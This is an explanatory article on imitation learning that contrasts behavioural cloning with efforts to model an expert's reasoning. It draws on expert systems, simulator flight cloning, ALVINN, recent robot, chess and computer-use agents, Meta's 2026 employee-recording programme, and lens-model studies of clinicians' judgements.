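# Copying an expert's decisions: behavioural cloning and models of the expert's reasoning

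## Two ways to copy a skilled person's decisions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples of someone using it. An engineer records what a driver, a doctor or a chess player saw and did, and trains the program to respond the same way. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the records contain situations and responses but not the person's reasons for choosing them. A different approach developed around the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that gave advice in a narrow field such as lung disease. Engineers began by asking a specialist to explain the reasons for their decisions. They wrote the answers down as rules and expected good rules to lead to good decisions.

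Either approach can produce a program that agrees with its expert nearly all the time. The two differ in what an engineer can justifiably believe about the cases where the program and the expert disagree, and about cases nobody has recorded yet.

### A nurse at the door

A nurse in an emergency department sorts arriving patients into those who must see a doctor now and those who can wait. The nurse is the *expert*, which here means the person or system whose decisions someone wants to copy, whatever their skill. The *observation* is the information the nurse has about each patient (age, complaint, pulse, breathing, skin colour), and the *action* is "now" or "wait". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each observation, or for the whole history of observations so far. It may involve chance, so the usual notation is π(a | o), the probability that policy π gives action a on observation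 o. A *trace* is the time-ordered record of one performance, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T, and its *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in it.

If each patient counts as a separate episode, T is 1. If the episode is a whole shift, T might be 60, and what the nurse sees later depends partly on what the nurse decided earlier. For example, a man told to wait at three o'clock may be back at the desk at four in a worse state.

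Suppose two nurses work the same triage desk on different nights. One counts warning signs, such as a fast pulse, fast breathing or low blood pressure, and sends through anyone with at least two. The other forecasts how the patient will be in an hour without treatment, based on what she thinks is wrong. The nurses make the same decision for most patients. Someone with a sprained ankle waits, and a grey, breathless man with a racing pulse goes straight in. But they disagree about a woman who has fallen from a horse and takes beta-blockers, tablets that slow the heart. Her blood pressure is a little low and her pulse looks normal. That is only one warning sign, so the counting nurse has her wait. The forecasting nurse suspects internal bleeding and sends her in, because she knows the tablets can stop the pulse from rising.

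If no patient like her arrives during the recorded nights, the two nurses would leave identical records for the same patients. A program that reproduces those records has matched the decisions, but we can't tell from the records whether it has also matched the process behind them. Both rules fit the data, so which one the program learns depends on the learning method and its built-in biases.

### Weak and strong equivalence

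Philosophers of psychology faced this problem when they asked what a computer simulation of thinking must have in common with the thinker. Miłkowski (2012), in *Is the mind is a Turing machine?*, says that Jerry Fodor distinguished between weak and strong equivalence of a simulation and its target in 1968. Miłkowski suspects that confusing the two is partly why people talk past each other about whether different mechanisms can implement the same mental state.

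Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* defines two kinds of equivalence between procedures, drawing on the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two procedures are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. They are *strongly equivalent* if their intermediate states also correspond. For any system that can run both, each intermediate state S of the first procedure must have exactly one counterpart f(S) in the second, and whenever the first leads from S₁ to S₂, the second must lead from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

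Buller works with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One formula that fits is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For the first five inputs, one of the brackets is zero, so the result is n. At 6, the product is 120, so the total is 126. But the computer might finish by adding (2n − n) rather than n, doubling the number and then subtracting it. The two versions always give the same answer, so they are weakly equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent, because the longer one includes a step that the shorter one lacks.

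The same sequence, with a small change, also fits the case of the nurses. Someone who had watched only the first five inputs would naturally conclude that the computer returns whatever number it receives. That rule is right for all five inputs but wrong by 120 at 6, so it is not even weakly equivalent to the real procedure. The counting and forecasting rules are not weakly equivalent to each other either, because they agreed on the patients who happened to turn up but would not agree on every possible patient. A program's high score against its expert shows only that the two agree on a sample. Weak equivalence requires the same output for every possible input, and strong equivalence also requires the same steps in between.

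Flanagan thought it too strict to demand that an explanation name the steps actually taken, and would have accepted any functionally equivalent description that fits the evidence. Buller replies that the two formulas are incompatible hypotheses about what the computer does between input and output, even if their outputs always agree, so a scientist who wants to understand the machine cannot accept both. Flanagan's tolerance seems harmless for an engineer who wants only the decisions, provided the agreement covers every input. But nobody can test every input, and knowing the process is useful to the engineer mainly for predicting decisions on the untested ones. Anyone who knew that the nurse was counting warning signs could have predicted her mistake with the beta-blockers.

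Evidence about the process has to come from something other than the answers, such as reaction times. Buller describes an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and, two seconds later, a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer when the list was longer, which suggests that they were searching through it item by item. An efficient searcher would stop on reaching the digit, which would give the same answers but take longer when the digit was later in the list. Reaction times did not depend on the digit's position, so people apparently searched the whole list each time.

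Sternberg's result is also evidence against assuming that the simplest procedure consistent with a person's answers is the one the person uses, because people in this case seem to use the wasteful one. Buller is more guarded about timing data. He argues that we can use such data to decide between rival procedures only if each kind of computational step goes with a particular kind of brain process. Without some such link, we can infer little about the steps from differences in timing.

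### What "behaviourist" means here

Behavioural cloning is named for the data it uses, and in that sense it is a behaviourist method. Philosophical behaviourism is a much stronger doctrine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks a version on which being intelligent in conversation is nothing more than being disposed, or at least able, to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block holds that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would have done in other circumstances, and one could still lack intelligence altogether because of how it processes information internally.

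An engineer can agree with Block on every point and still train a clone, because leaving the nurse's thoughts out of the training data implies nothing about whether she has any. Including them doesn't commit anyone to dualism, the view that the mind is immaterial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* recounts that Fodor distinguished dualism from mentalism, which explains behaviour by mental states, and that he thought the behaviourists' philosophical allies made a basic error in confusing the two.

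One standard objection to philosophical behaviourism, which Block credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, does apply to the engineering, though. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone he is offered only if he knows what it is and does not mind owing the giver a favour. What a desire leads to depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, so no single desire has its own characteristic behaviour. This also makes it risky to infer goals from actions, because several combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same act.

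Even a bare record of behaviour involves some interpretation. Fodor, in *Explanations in Psychology*, points out that a rat has learned to press a bar whether it uses its left paw or its right, and that experimenters have to treat these different movements as one response. Conversely, two movements that look the same may come from quite different psychological processes. The nurse may say "wait" because the ankle is only sprained or because every bed is full, and the two look alike on the form. Whoever decides that the record needs only two categories has already judged which differences matter, and a clone inherits that judgement.

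### The bottleneck, and a way round it

The builders of expert systems intended to capture the expert's reasoning process. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how his group at Stanford built PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Engineers and a lung specialist in San Francisco went through 100 cases chosen to cover the range of disease. The engineers wrote his knowledge down as 55 rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion", ran the rules on more cases, and returned to him with the errors. The gaps and inconsistencies sometimes surprised or frustrated him. On 150 new cases, PUFF's conclusions agreed with the specialist's roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team defined agreement. The whole project took under 50 hours of the specialist's time.

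Work on PUFF went quickly, but Feigenbaum did not think that getting knowledge out of experts was easy in general. He called it "the bottleneck problem" in building such programs. He thought it was difficult because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", not because experts kept secrets. He believed a patient outsider could uncover this private knowledge by taking the expert through many specific problems.

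Seven years later Donald Michie, who ran a machine-intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, was less hopeful. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985), a lecture he gave in April 1984, he remarked that at most ten expert systems were actually earning money. He distinguished three things that the word "expertise" tends to blur. *Know-how* is the skill itself, *say-how* is what the expert can put into words, and *show-how* is the skill on display in actual decisions. The Stanford method turned know-how into say-how and then into a program, so the program could capture only what the expert could put into words. Tests in his laboratory had convinced Michie that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it an expert can articulate. He called the results conclusive, although the lecture gives no figures for them.

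Michie's way round the bottleneck, the "northwest passage", came from watching how experts train people. A master mostly teaches an apprentice through a carefully graded series of examples, rather than by reciting rules, and leaves the apprentice to work out what the examples have in common. Michie proposed teaching computers the same way. The expert supplies example decisions, an induction algorithm (a procedure that derives general rules from particular cases) turns them into a decision tree, and the expert reads the tree and adds new examples wherever it looks wrong. Michie could already cite successes, including a comparison on soybean diseases in which induced rules outperformed the specialist's own.

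The expert still has to put some knowledge into words under this scheme, because the algorithm needs a list of the features worth measuring, and Michie knew of no source for that list except the specialist. The resulting rules could also be unreadable. The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan used his induction program ID3 on a chess ending, rook against knight, to tell whether the side with the knight was about to lose. From 49 features and 715 examples, it took 34 seconds to produce a decision tree that matched the accuracy of a program Quinlan had spent months writing by hand and ran five times faster, but a chess master could make no sense of the tree. Michie's remedy was to break a large problem into a hierarchy of small ones and induce a short rule for each. This helps, but such a hierarchy is already a partial account of how the decision is made.

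Not all of Michie's examples copy an expert. One of his students, Helmut Braun, built a program to predict the Dow Jones share index two weeks ahead. He tried training it on a successful professional's past forecasts and, separately, on what the index had actually done. Training on the forecasts produces a copy of the forecaster, mistakes included. Training on the index doesn't copy anyone, though it may well produce better predictions, as Michie expected.

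### Where information about the process comes from

Recent work on language models, which produce text one small piece, or token, at a time, draws a contrast similar to Michie's. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) imagine a mathematics student who either sees only a master's finished proofs or also sees the false starts and abandoned ideas. In their formal version, *end-to-end supervision* gives the learner each question with its final answer, and *chain-of-thought supervision* also gives all the intermediate tokens. In both cases the learner is judged only on its final answers, so the steps are there to help it learn, and it can reach the right answers in a different way without penalty. The model also assumes that the recorded steps produced the answer, which may not hold for what a human expert says while working.

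An engineer can learn about the process behind an expert's decisions in three ways. The first is to ask the expert, through interviews, think-aloud reports or structured tasks. The second is to infer the expert's goals, beliefs and way of planning by looking for a combination under which the recorded actions make sense. The third is to record the intermediate steps while the expert works, and train the program to produce those steps along with the decision. Only inference can start from the same recordings as cloning, but it also requires an assumption about how people choose, and its accuracy depends on that assumption.

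Whichever route produced a policy, the same questions apply to it:

- Does it match the expert on familiar cases? For the nurse, this means comparing answers on patients much like those in the records but kept out of training. PUFF's 150 cases were a test of this kind.

- Does it hold up when it acts alone? Over a whole shift the program's own decisions help determine who is at the desk an hour later, and its mistakes may bring about situations that the nurse never let arise.

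- Does it transfer to new conditions? A program that had picked up the counting rule might do well for years and then fail at a hospital with many heart patients, where beta-blockers are common.

- Can anyone check its reasons? If the program reports that it sent a man in because of his racing pulse, someone should be able to change the pulse, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the decision changes.

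## Learning a policy from recorded observations and actions

Under the scheme Michie set out in 1984, the expert still had to supply example decisions one case at a time. This is practical for diagnosing soybean diseases but much less so for landing a plane, because a pilot makes hundreds of small adjustments and could not list them afterwards. Michie and two colleagues therefore tried learning from recordings of a skill in progress, starting with pole balancing in 1990. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls the pole-balancing work the first demonstration of behavioural cloning. He recommends the method for "sub-cognitive" skills, which people exercise without conscious thought. In his view, skilled operators usually know their goal at each stage but cannot describe the movements that achieve it.

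### From recording to running

Cloning someone's decisions takes five steps.

1. Record the expert at work. The engineer logs the situation and the expert's action, either at regular intervals or each time the expert does something.

2. Choose the input variables. For the triage nurse these might be age, pulse and blood pressure. A variable that the engineer leaves out cannot affect the clone's decisions, however much it affected the expert's.

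3. Pair each action with the observation that prompted it. People take time to react, so the situation at the moment of a keypress is not quite the one the person was responding to. A common remedy is to pair the action with the observation from a fixed interval earlier.

4. Fit a policy, such as a decision tree or a neural network, to the pairs.

5. Run the policy in the expert's place, where its errors can build on each other.

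### What the objective rewards

The fitting step needs a way to score candidate policies. Suppose the recording contains N pairs of observation oᵢ and action aᵢ, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy. The standard choice is to look for the θ that maximises the average log-likelihood,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ).

*Behavioral Cloning*, a documentation page for the machine-learning toolkit Garage, defines the method as training a policy to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. The score for each observation-action pair is the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the expert's action. This score is −0.11 at probability 0.9, −0.69 at 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01, so the penalty is far larger when the policy nearly rules out the expert's action than when it gives that action even odds.

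Suppose 100 patients look identical on the triage form, and the nurse sent 70 of them straight in. If the clone sends such patients in with probability p, its total score on them is 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.7, where its slope, 70/p − 30/(1 − p), is zero, so the best-scoring clone copies the nurse's frequencies. The score is the same whether the nurse made the other 30 wait by mistake or because of something the form doesn't record. If the engineer has the clone draw its actions at random from its probabilities, it will make about 30 in every 100 such patients wait, but if it always takes the most probable action, it will send them all in.

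When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, a common simplification is to assume that the expert's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around a central value. Maximising the likelihood then amounts to minimising the squared error, and the best single prediction is the average action. That average can be a very bad action. If half the drivers in a recording steer left around a tree and half steer right, the average steering angle takes the car into the tree.

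The formula also gives every pair the same weight, however much the action matters. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, sampled a simulated F-16 every tenth of a second while Camacho flew level turns. Moments when he left a control alone outnumbered moments when he changed it by 36 to 1. A policy that never touched the controls would have agreed with him about 97% of the time but would never have completed a turn. They therefore trained one tree on equal numbers of both kinds of moment to decide whether to change a control, and another to decide how large the change should be.

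With unlimited data, maximising the log-likelihood is the same as minimising

E_{o∼d_E} [ KL( π_E(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ],

where π_E is the expert's policy, d_E is the distribution of situations that the expert gets into, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This quantity reaches zero when the clone's probabilities match the expert's in every situation the expert meets. It can reach zero only under realisability, which means that the expert's true policy is among those the learner can represent. Situations that the expert never meets contribute nothing, so a clone can have a perfect score and still do anything at all in them.

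The formula also has no term for results, which is a large part of the method's appeal. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning vs. Imitation*, Shkurti recommends learning from demonstrations for control problems in which it is hard to write down a dense cost function, a formula that scores every move. For example, one can record a good driver without having to define good driving.

### Three pilots and 90,000 events

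Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, applied cloning to a complete flight in a simulator. Michie was one of the four authors. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, using a mouse as the control stick and the keyboard for thrust and flaps. The plan had seven stages:

1. Take off and climb until the altitude is 2,000 feet.
2. Stop climbing and hold that height until the plane is 32,000 feet away from its starting point.
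3. Turn right to a compass heading of about 330°.
4. About 42,000 feet north of the start, turn left and head back towards the runway.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend.
7. Land.

The simulator logged an entry whenever a pilot changed a control. Each entry had 20 values. Fifteen described the plane's state, including its altitude, airspeed, position, fuel and the angles of its nose and wings. The other five were the control settings, including one for a rudder that nobody used. A flight could produce up to 1,000 entries, and all the flights together produced about 90,000.

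Sammut and colleagues then had to work out what each action was a response to, though Sammut admits "there is no way of knowing". A pilot takes at least a second to react to something sudden, but often anticipates where the plane is about to be and prepares the response before the stimulus arrives. The team settled for a fixed, estimated delay. The simulator kept its recent states in memory, and the log paired each action with the state from that much earlier. When the finished autopilot flew, the team delayed its actions by the same amount.

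The log also needed cleaning. To bank left, a pilot pushes the stick left for a moment and then centres it, and the log recorded all the positions in between. The team kept only the points where the stick was steady or at the end of a movement. Their induction program, C4.5, a successor to Quinlan's ID3, could choose only among named categories, so they divided each control's range into bands. They set the bands separately for each pilot because the pilots flew differently. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by repeatedly tipping the nose up and down. For the same reason, they built a separate autopilot from each of the three pilots' data.

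For every stage, C4.5 built four decision trees, one each for the elevators (which tip the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the plane), the thrust and the flaps, making 28 trees per pilot. C4.5 splits the cases on one variable at a time to find groups in which the pilot mostly did the same thing, rather than maximising the log-likelihood directly. Once the splits are fixed, the proportions of each action within a group are the maximum-likelihood probabilities, by the same argument as for the nurse's 70 patients.

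The team then pruned the trees until the autopilot could no longer fly the plane, and kept the smallest version that still worked. How much of each tree remained therefore depended on trial flights in the simulator as well as the pilots' recordings. The trial flights provided information about outcomes, which the log-likelihood leaves out.

One of the trees for take-off, learned from a single pilot, keeps the stick level if the nose is more than 4° above the horizon or the plane is standing still, and otherwise pulls the stick back hard. Because of the built-in delay, the nose kept rising past 4° and usually ended up at 11°, close to the angle the pilot usually reached. The pilot therefore probably never had 4° in mind. It is the angle at which easing off gives about the right climb, given the delay. Someone who read the tree as a description of the pilot's intentions would get the angle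 wrong, even though the tree reproduces the pilot's take-off fairly closely.

The trees for the big left turn are more complicated, and Sammut gives a heavily pruned version of two of them. The roller tree banks the plane until its wings tilt by more than 8°. The elevator tree keeps the nose level at first, pulls back gently once the tilt passes 2°, and pulls back harder past 10°. Neither tree refers to the other, but the rollers tilt the plane and the tilt triggers the elevators, which produces the coordinated movement a steep turn requires. The autopilots also flew very smoothly, since pruning had removed many of the pilots' mistakes.

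### How much the engineers put in

Although nobody asked the pilots for their reasons, a good deal of human understanding went into the autopilots before C4.5 ran. The engineers chose the 20 variables, the length of the delay, the bands for each control and the filter for stick movements. Most importantly, they chose the seven stages, so C4.5 did not have to learn that a flight has a climb, a turn and a descent. Hand-written code determined when each stage was over and which trees should take control next. Sammut argues that it was fair to give the learning program the stages because the team had also told the pilots what they were.

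Using a list of stages may be fair, but the list describes what the pilot is trying to do at each point, so it is a small part of the mental-state model that cloning supposedly does without. Camacho and Brazdil are open about this in their account of the method. A high-level module represents the pilot's planning and monitoring, and a low-level module represents the pilot's reactions, but only the low-level module is learned from the recordings.

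How much help cloning needs depends on the task. Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko cloned people operating a simulated container crane, which carries a load on a rope and must set it down without any swing. Sammut reports that they did not need to divide the job into stages. The simulator had six measured variables and two controls. Six of their volunteers learned with a moving picture of the crane. Six others saw only instruments showing the six values, did not know that the system was a crane, and were told only to bring the values to certain targets. The second group did just as well. Sammut concludes that a mental picture of the machinery gave no advantage, as one would expect of a skill too fast for conscious reasoning. That is encouraging for cloning, since the recordings contain no such picture. However, knowing that the system was a crane might have helped if it had developed a fault,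 and the experiment didn't test this.

### Brittle clones

Neither the flight clones nor the crane clones could cope with much change in the starting conditions or with disturbances along the way. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, add that the rule sets were often large and hard to understand. This was disappointing, since researchers had chosen decision trees partly because people can read them.

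Sammut attributes some of the trouble to the recordings. In still air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the log contains few examples of getting back on course. In 1994 Arentz added random disturbances to the simulator while the pilots flew. The pilots then had to keep making corrections, and the resulting clones could handle varied conditions. This is good evidence that the fault lay partly in the conditions under which the pilots were recorded, and not only in the learning method.

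Bain and Sammut argue that more eventful recordings help only up to a point, because these clones have no representation of a goal. A pilot who is too low knows that the plane must climb, and can raise the nose or open the throttle. The clone has only a table of situations and responses, so in a completely new situation it cannot work out which action would serve the purpose, and it can fail entirely. Bain and Sammut proposed learning the goals separately from the actions that achieve them.

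Camacho and Brazdil also had the clone learn how to correct a deviation from a target, such as a set altitude or bank angle, so that it did not have to memorise a control setting for every situation. It succeeded on all 90 test turns, which had randomly chosen targets. The test was fairly lenient, since any flight that did not crash counted as a success, and half of the turns had supplied the training data. Still, the clone was considerably more robust than earlier ones.

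According to Camacho and Brazdil, the 1992 flight study and a 1994 study by Michie and Camacho both revealed a lack of robustness. Michie and Camacho also published a note, "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction", in *AI Magazine* Vol. 16 No. 2 (1995).

Some clones of the period were more robust. Kerr and Kibira, whose work Sammut also reviews, copied a person who assigned workers to stations on a telephone production line. They logged the person's decisions over 200 shifts, then tested the clone on 25 simulated shifts with random variations. The clone achieved significantly better throughput than a scheduler built with conventional optimisation, and did at least as well as the person. It probably did well because a production scheduler mostly deals with disturbances, such as machine breakdowns and sick workers. An ordinary record of the job therefore contains many more recoveries than a record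 of a calm flight.

### ALVINN

Neural networks let researchers avoid choosing input variables, such as the distance to the edge of the road, by hand. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small network that steered a van using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a laser range finder. It had 29 units between its inputs and outputs, and 45 output units that represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads labelled with the correct steering, and drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Later versions learned by watching a person drive.

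Pomerleau met the same difficulty as the flight researchers. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recording contains hardly any examples of returning to it. Where Arentz had disturbed the simulator, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image so that the van seemed to have drifted, and labelled it with the steering that would bring the van back. These labels came from a simple geometric model of driving, not from the driver. Although Pomerleau had removed the hand-picked variables, his method still needed some human knowledge of the task.

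### Larger recordings

Guevarra et al. (2023), in *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, used behavioural cloning to train an agent on manoeuvres by qualified flight instructors, then compared students' actions with the agent's decisions to detect errors and give feedback. They concentrated on straight and level flight. A student who needs correcting has usually drifted, which a good instructor seldom does, so this kind of agent needs to make good decisions in situations that recordings of instructors tend to lack.

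Most recent systems use large neural networks and far more data, with the log-likelihood objective or a similar one. In robotics, the recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot's arms by remote control while the system logs the camera images and the commands. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tested policies trained on nearly 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks. The tests included about 1,800 trials on real robots, and the people who ran them did not know which policy was controlling the robot. Policies first trained on the demonstrations of many tasks needed roughly a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task as policies trained on that task alone.

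Chess is a purer case, because a program meant to play like a person should copy the person's mistakes too. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2025), Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a program called Allie on records of online games to predict a player's next move, how long the player will think, and when the player will resign. They had it play people rated from 1000 to 2600 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. With look-ahead search added, which goes beyond behavioural cloning, Allie's strength was on average within 49 points of the level it was supposed to match. Without search, the gap was considerably larger, so learning to predict players' moves was evidently not enough to reproduce their strength.

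For agents that operate a computer, the observation is the screen and the action is a click or a keystroke. For *OpenCUA* (2025), Wang and colleagues collected about 22,600 recorded tasks across three operating systems and more than 200 applications and websites. A model they trained on these recordings completed 34.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of computer use. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the project's treatment of timing is still useful. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the correct button, so a model trained on that image could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues instead used the last distinct image before the mouse began to move. The pilots' reaction time posed the same problem, though here the recording offers some evidence of when the action began. They also had a language model write reasoning for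 each step afterwards, so their agent learned from this reasoning as well as from what people saw and did.

### Recording an office

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would begin collecting data of this kind from their work computers. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which relays internal memos seen by Reuters, the software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. The tool, named the Model Capability Initiative, was part of an effort to build agents that could carry out work tasks on their own.

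Meta's explanation closely fits the case for cloning. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which said that models were good at research and coding but still lacked "some of the basic ways that humans use computers", such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. These are sub-cognitive skills in Sammut's sense, since few people could explain how they use a dropdown menu or would think to write it down.

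Such a log would have some old problems as training data. If the snapshots are only occasional, many clicks will have no image of the screen that prompted them. The 1992 pilots all flew one plan with known stages, but a log of office work doesn't by itself show what the employee was trying to get done, so someone would have to infer the goal or ask the employee.

Meta at first gave its employees no way to opt out, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build systems to replace them. In June the company let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive work. On 23 June, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that Meta had paused the whole programme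 after leaving sensitive data exposed. Business Standard adds that an engineer had found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations.

Meta said the programme was suspended rather than cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. As of mid-September 2026, the company had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them.

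## What a model of a judge's outputs captures and what it leaves open

Decades before anyone used behavioural cloning to copy a pilot, psychologists were copying experts' judgements with a much simpler tool, the weighted sum. They wanted to know how clinicians combined the facts about a patient, and they found that the copy often made better predictions than the clinician. Their work shows how a copy can outperform the expert and how little a good copy may reveal about the expert's thinking.

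### Fitting an equation to a judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the method. The researcher reduces each case to a fixed list of numbers, called cues, so that every judge has the same information and nothing else. The judge rates many cases, and the researcher looks for the weights b₁, …, b_k that bring

b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_kX_k

as close as possible to the ratings, where X₁ to X_k are the cues and "close" means the smallest total squared error. This is behavioural cloning with a horizon of 1 and a very restricted policy. Each cue moves the rating by a fixed amount per point, whatever the other cues are. No such equation can represent a nurse who finds a normal pulse reassuring in most patients but ignores it in someone taking beta-blockers.

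Even so, these equations can fit very well. One of Hoffman's judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The best weighted sum had a correlation of .95 with the judge's ratings, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the judge rated the same people again several days later, the reliability of the ratings was only .88, so the equation matched the judge's ratings more closely than the judge's own repeat ratings did. For a second judge, the equation's correlation was .83, and about 18% of the variation in the ratings remained unexplained after Hoffman allowed for unreliability. That judge may have been doing something that a weighted sum misses.

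### The lens model

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such an equation could do the judge's task better than the judge, even though the researcher had fitted it without using any correct answers. He had reason to expect that it could, because people get bored, tired and distracted, and give different answers to the same case on different days, whereas an equation always gives the same answer.

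Goldberg tested the idea on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than any single score, in which case a weighted sum of the scores should have done badly.

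Goldberg analysed the results with the lens model, an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's that Kenneth Hammond and colleagues turned into mathematics in 1964. It treats the judge and the world as two separate functions of the same cues. The researcher fits one weighted sum to the judge's ratings and another to the true outcomes. The judge's accuracy is then

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

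Every term is a correlation:

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.

- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.

- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own equation. It measures how consistently the judge behaves like a weighted sum.

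- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as the world does.

- C is the correlation between what the two equations miss. If it is positive, the judge's departures from the equation contain some real knowledge, for example about patterns.

Replacing the judge with the judge's equation sets R_s to 1, so the second term disappears and the model's accuracy is r_m = G·R_e.

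Averaged over Goldberg's 29 clinicians, the values for all 861 patients were G = .68, R_e = .46, R_s = .77 and C = .08. The model's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46 = .31. For the clinician, the first term is .68 × .46 × .77 = .24 and the second is .08 × .89 × .64 = .05, which add up to .29. Goldberg's figure is .28, which differs slightly because he averaged each quantity separately, and the product of averages need not equal the average of the products.

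The models had the advantage because the clinicians lost about .07 in accuracy by departing from their own weights and regained less than .05 from the departures that were well judged. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

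The improvement is consistent but small, and a correlation of .31 is too low to help patients much. A simple formula that Goldberg had derived from the actual diagnoses reached .44, compared with .39 for the best clinician. When the right answers are available, it makes more sense to learn from them than to copy an expert's judgments.

### Random error and shared error

A simple model fitted to a judge is more accurate than the judge only when removing noise raises accuracy by more than losing some of the judge's knowledge lowers it. One of Goldberg's results shows a case where it didn't. He averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and fitted an equation to the averages. The averaged ratings had an accuracy of .35, better than the typical clinician or the typical model, but the equation's accuracy was only .33. Averaging had largely cancelled out the clinicians' lapses, raising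 R_s from .77 to .89 and leaving little noise for the equation to remove. C had also risen to .13, so the equation discarded more real knowledge than the models of individual clinicians did.

Michie and his colleagues found the same thing in pole balancing, where a clone could control the pole more steadily than the person it had learned from. They called this the *clean-up effect*. The pruned autopilots in *Learning to Fly* flew smoothly for a similar reason, since a small tree is too simple to reproduce a pilot's occasional slips, just as a weighted sum is too simple to reproduce a clinician's occasional lapses.

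A large neural network has no such built-in limit, and with enough data it can learn how often people slip as well as what they usually do. Such a clone slips less often than the people it copies only when it favours its most probable actions, as in the triage example.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on online games between players rated no higher than 1000. The model played at about 1500 when it almost always chose its most probable move. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the move most of them would make is often better than the move any one of them makes. This is closer to Goldberg's averaged clinicians than to his models of individual clinicians, because the benefit comes from pooling many people.

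None of these methods removes a mistake that a judge makes every time, or that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also weight that information wrongly. In the lens equation, such a misconception lowers G, and making the judge perfectly consistent does not raise it. If G is negative, so that the judge tends to read the cues backwards, consistency can make the judgments less accurate, because the noise had been diluting the error. Suppose no nurse in a hospital knows what beta-blockers do to the pulse. A program that copies the nurses' combined decisions will make bleeding patients on beta-blockers wait, and will do so more consistently than any of the nurses did.

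Goldberg had studied one task. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens-model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. Judges' accuracy averaged .55 and that of their models .64. The second figure may be slightly too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it as G·R_e from the published statistics and did not test the models on new cases. Still, the models were more accurate on average for every type of task and judge compared. The gain was larger when the outcome was predictable, when the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, and when researchers supplied the cues instead of leaving the judges to find them.

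Most of these were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues unrelated to one another, and a weighted sum suits such tasks well. Experts' departures from their equations were also better informed than novices', with an average C of .17 against .03. Some of that difference may be skill at reading patterns, but Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C also rises if judges use information the researchers did not record.

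### Predicting without describing

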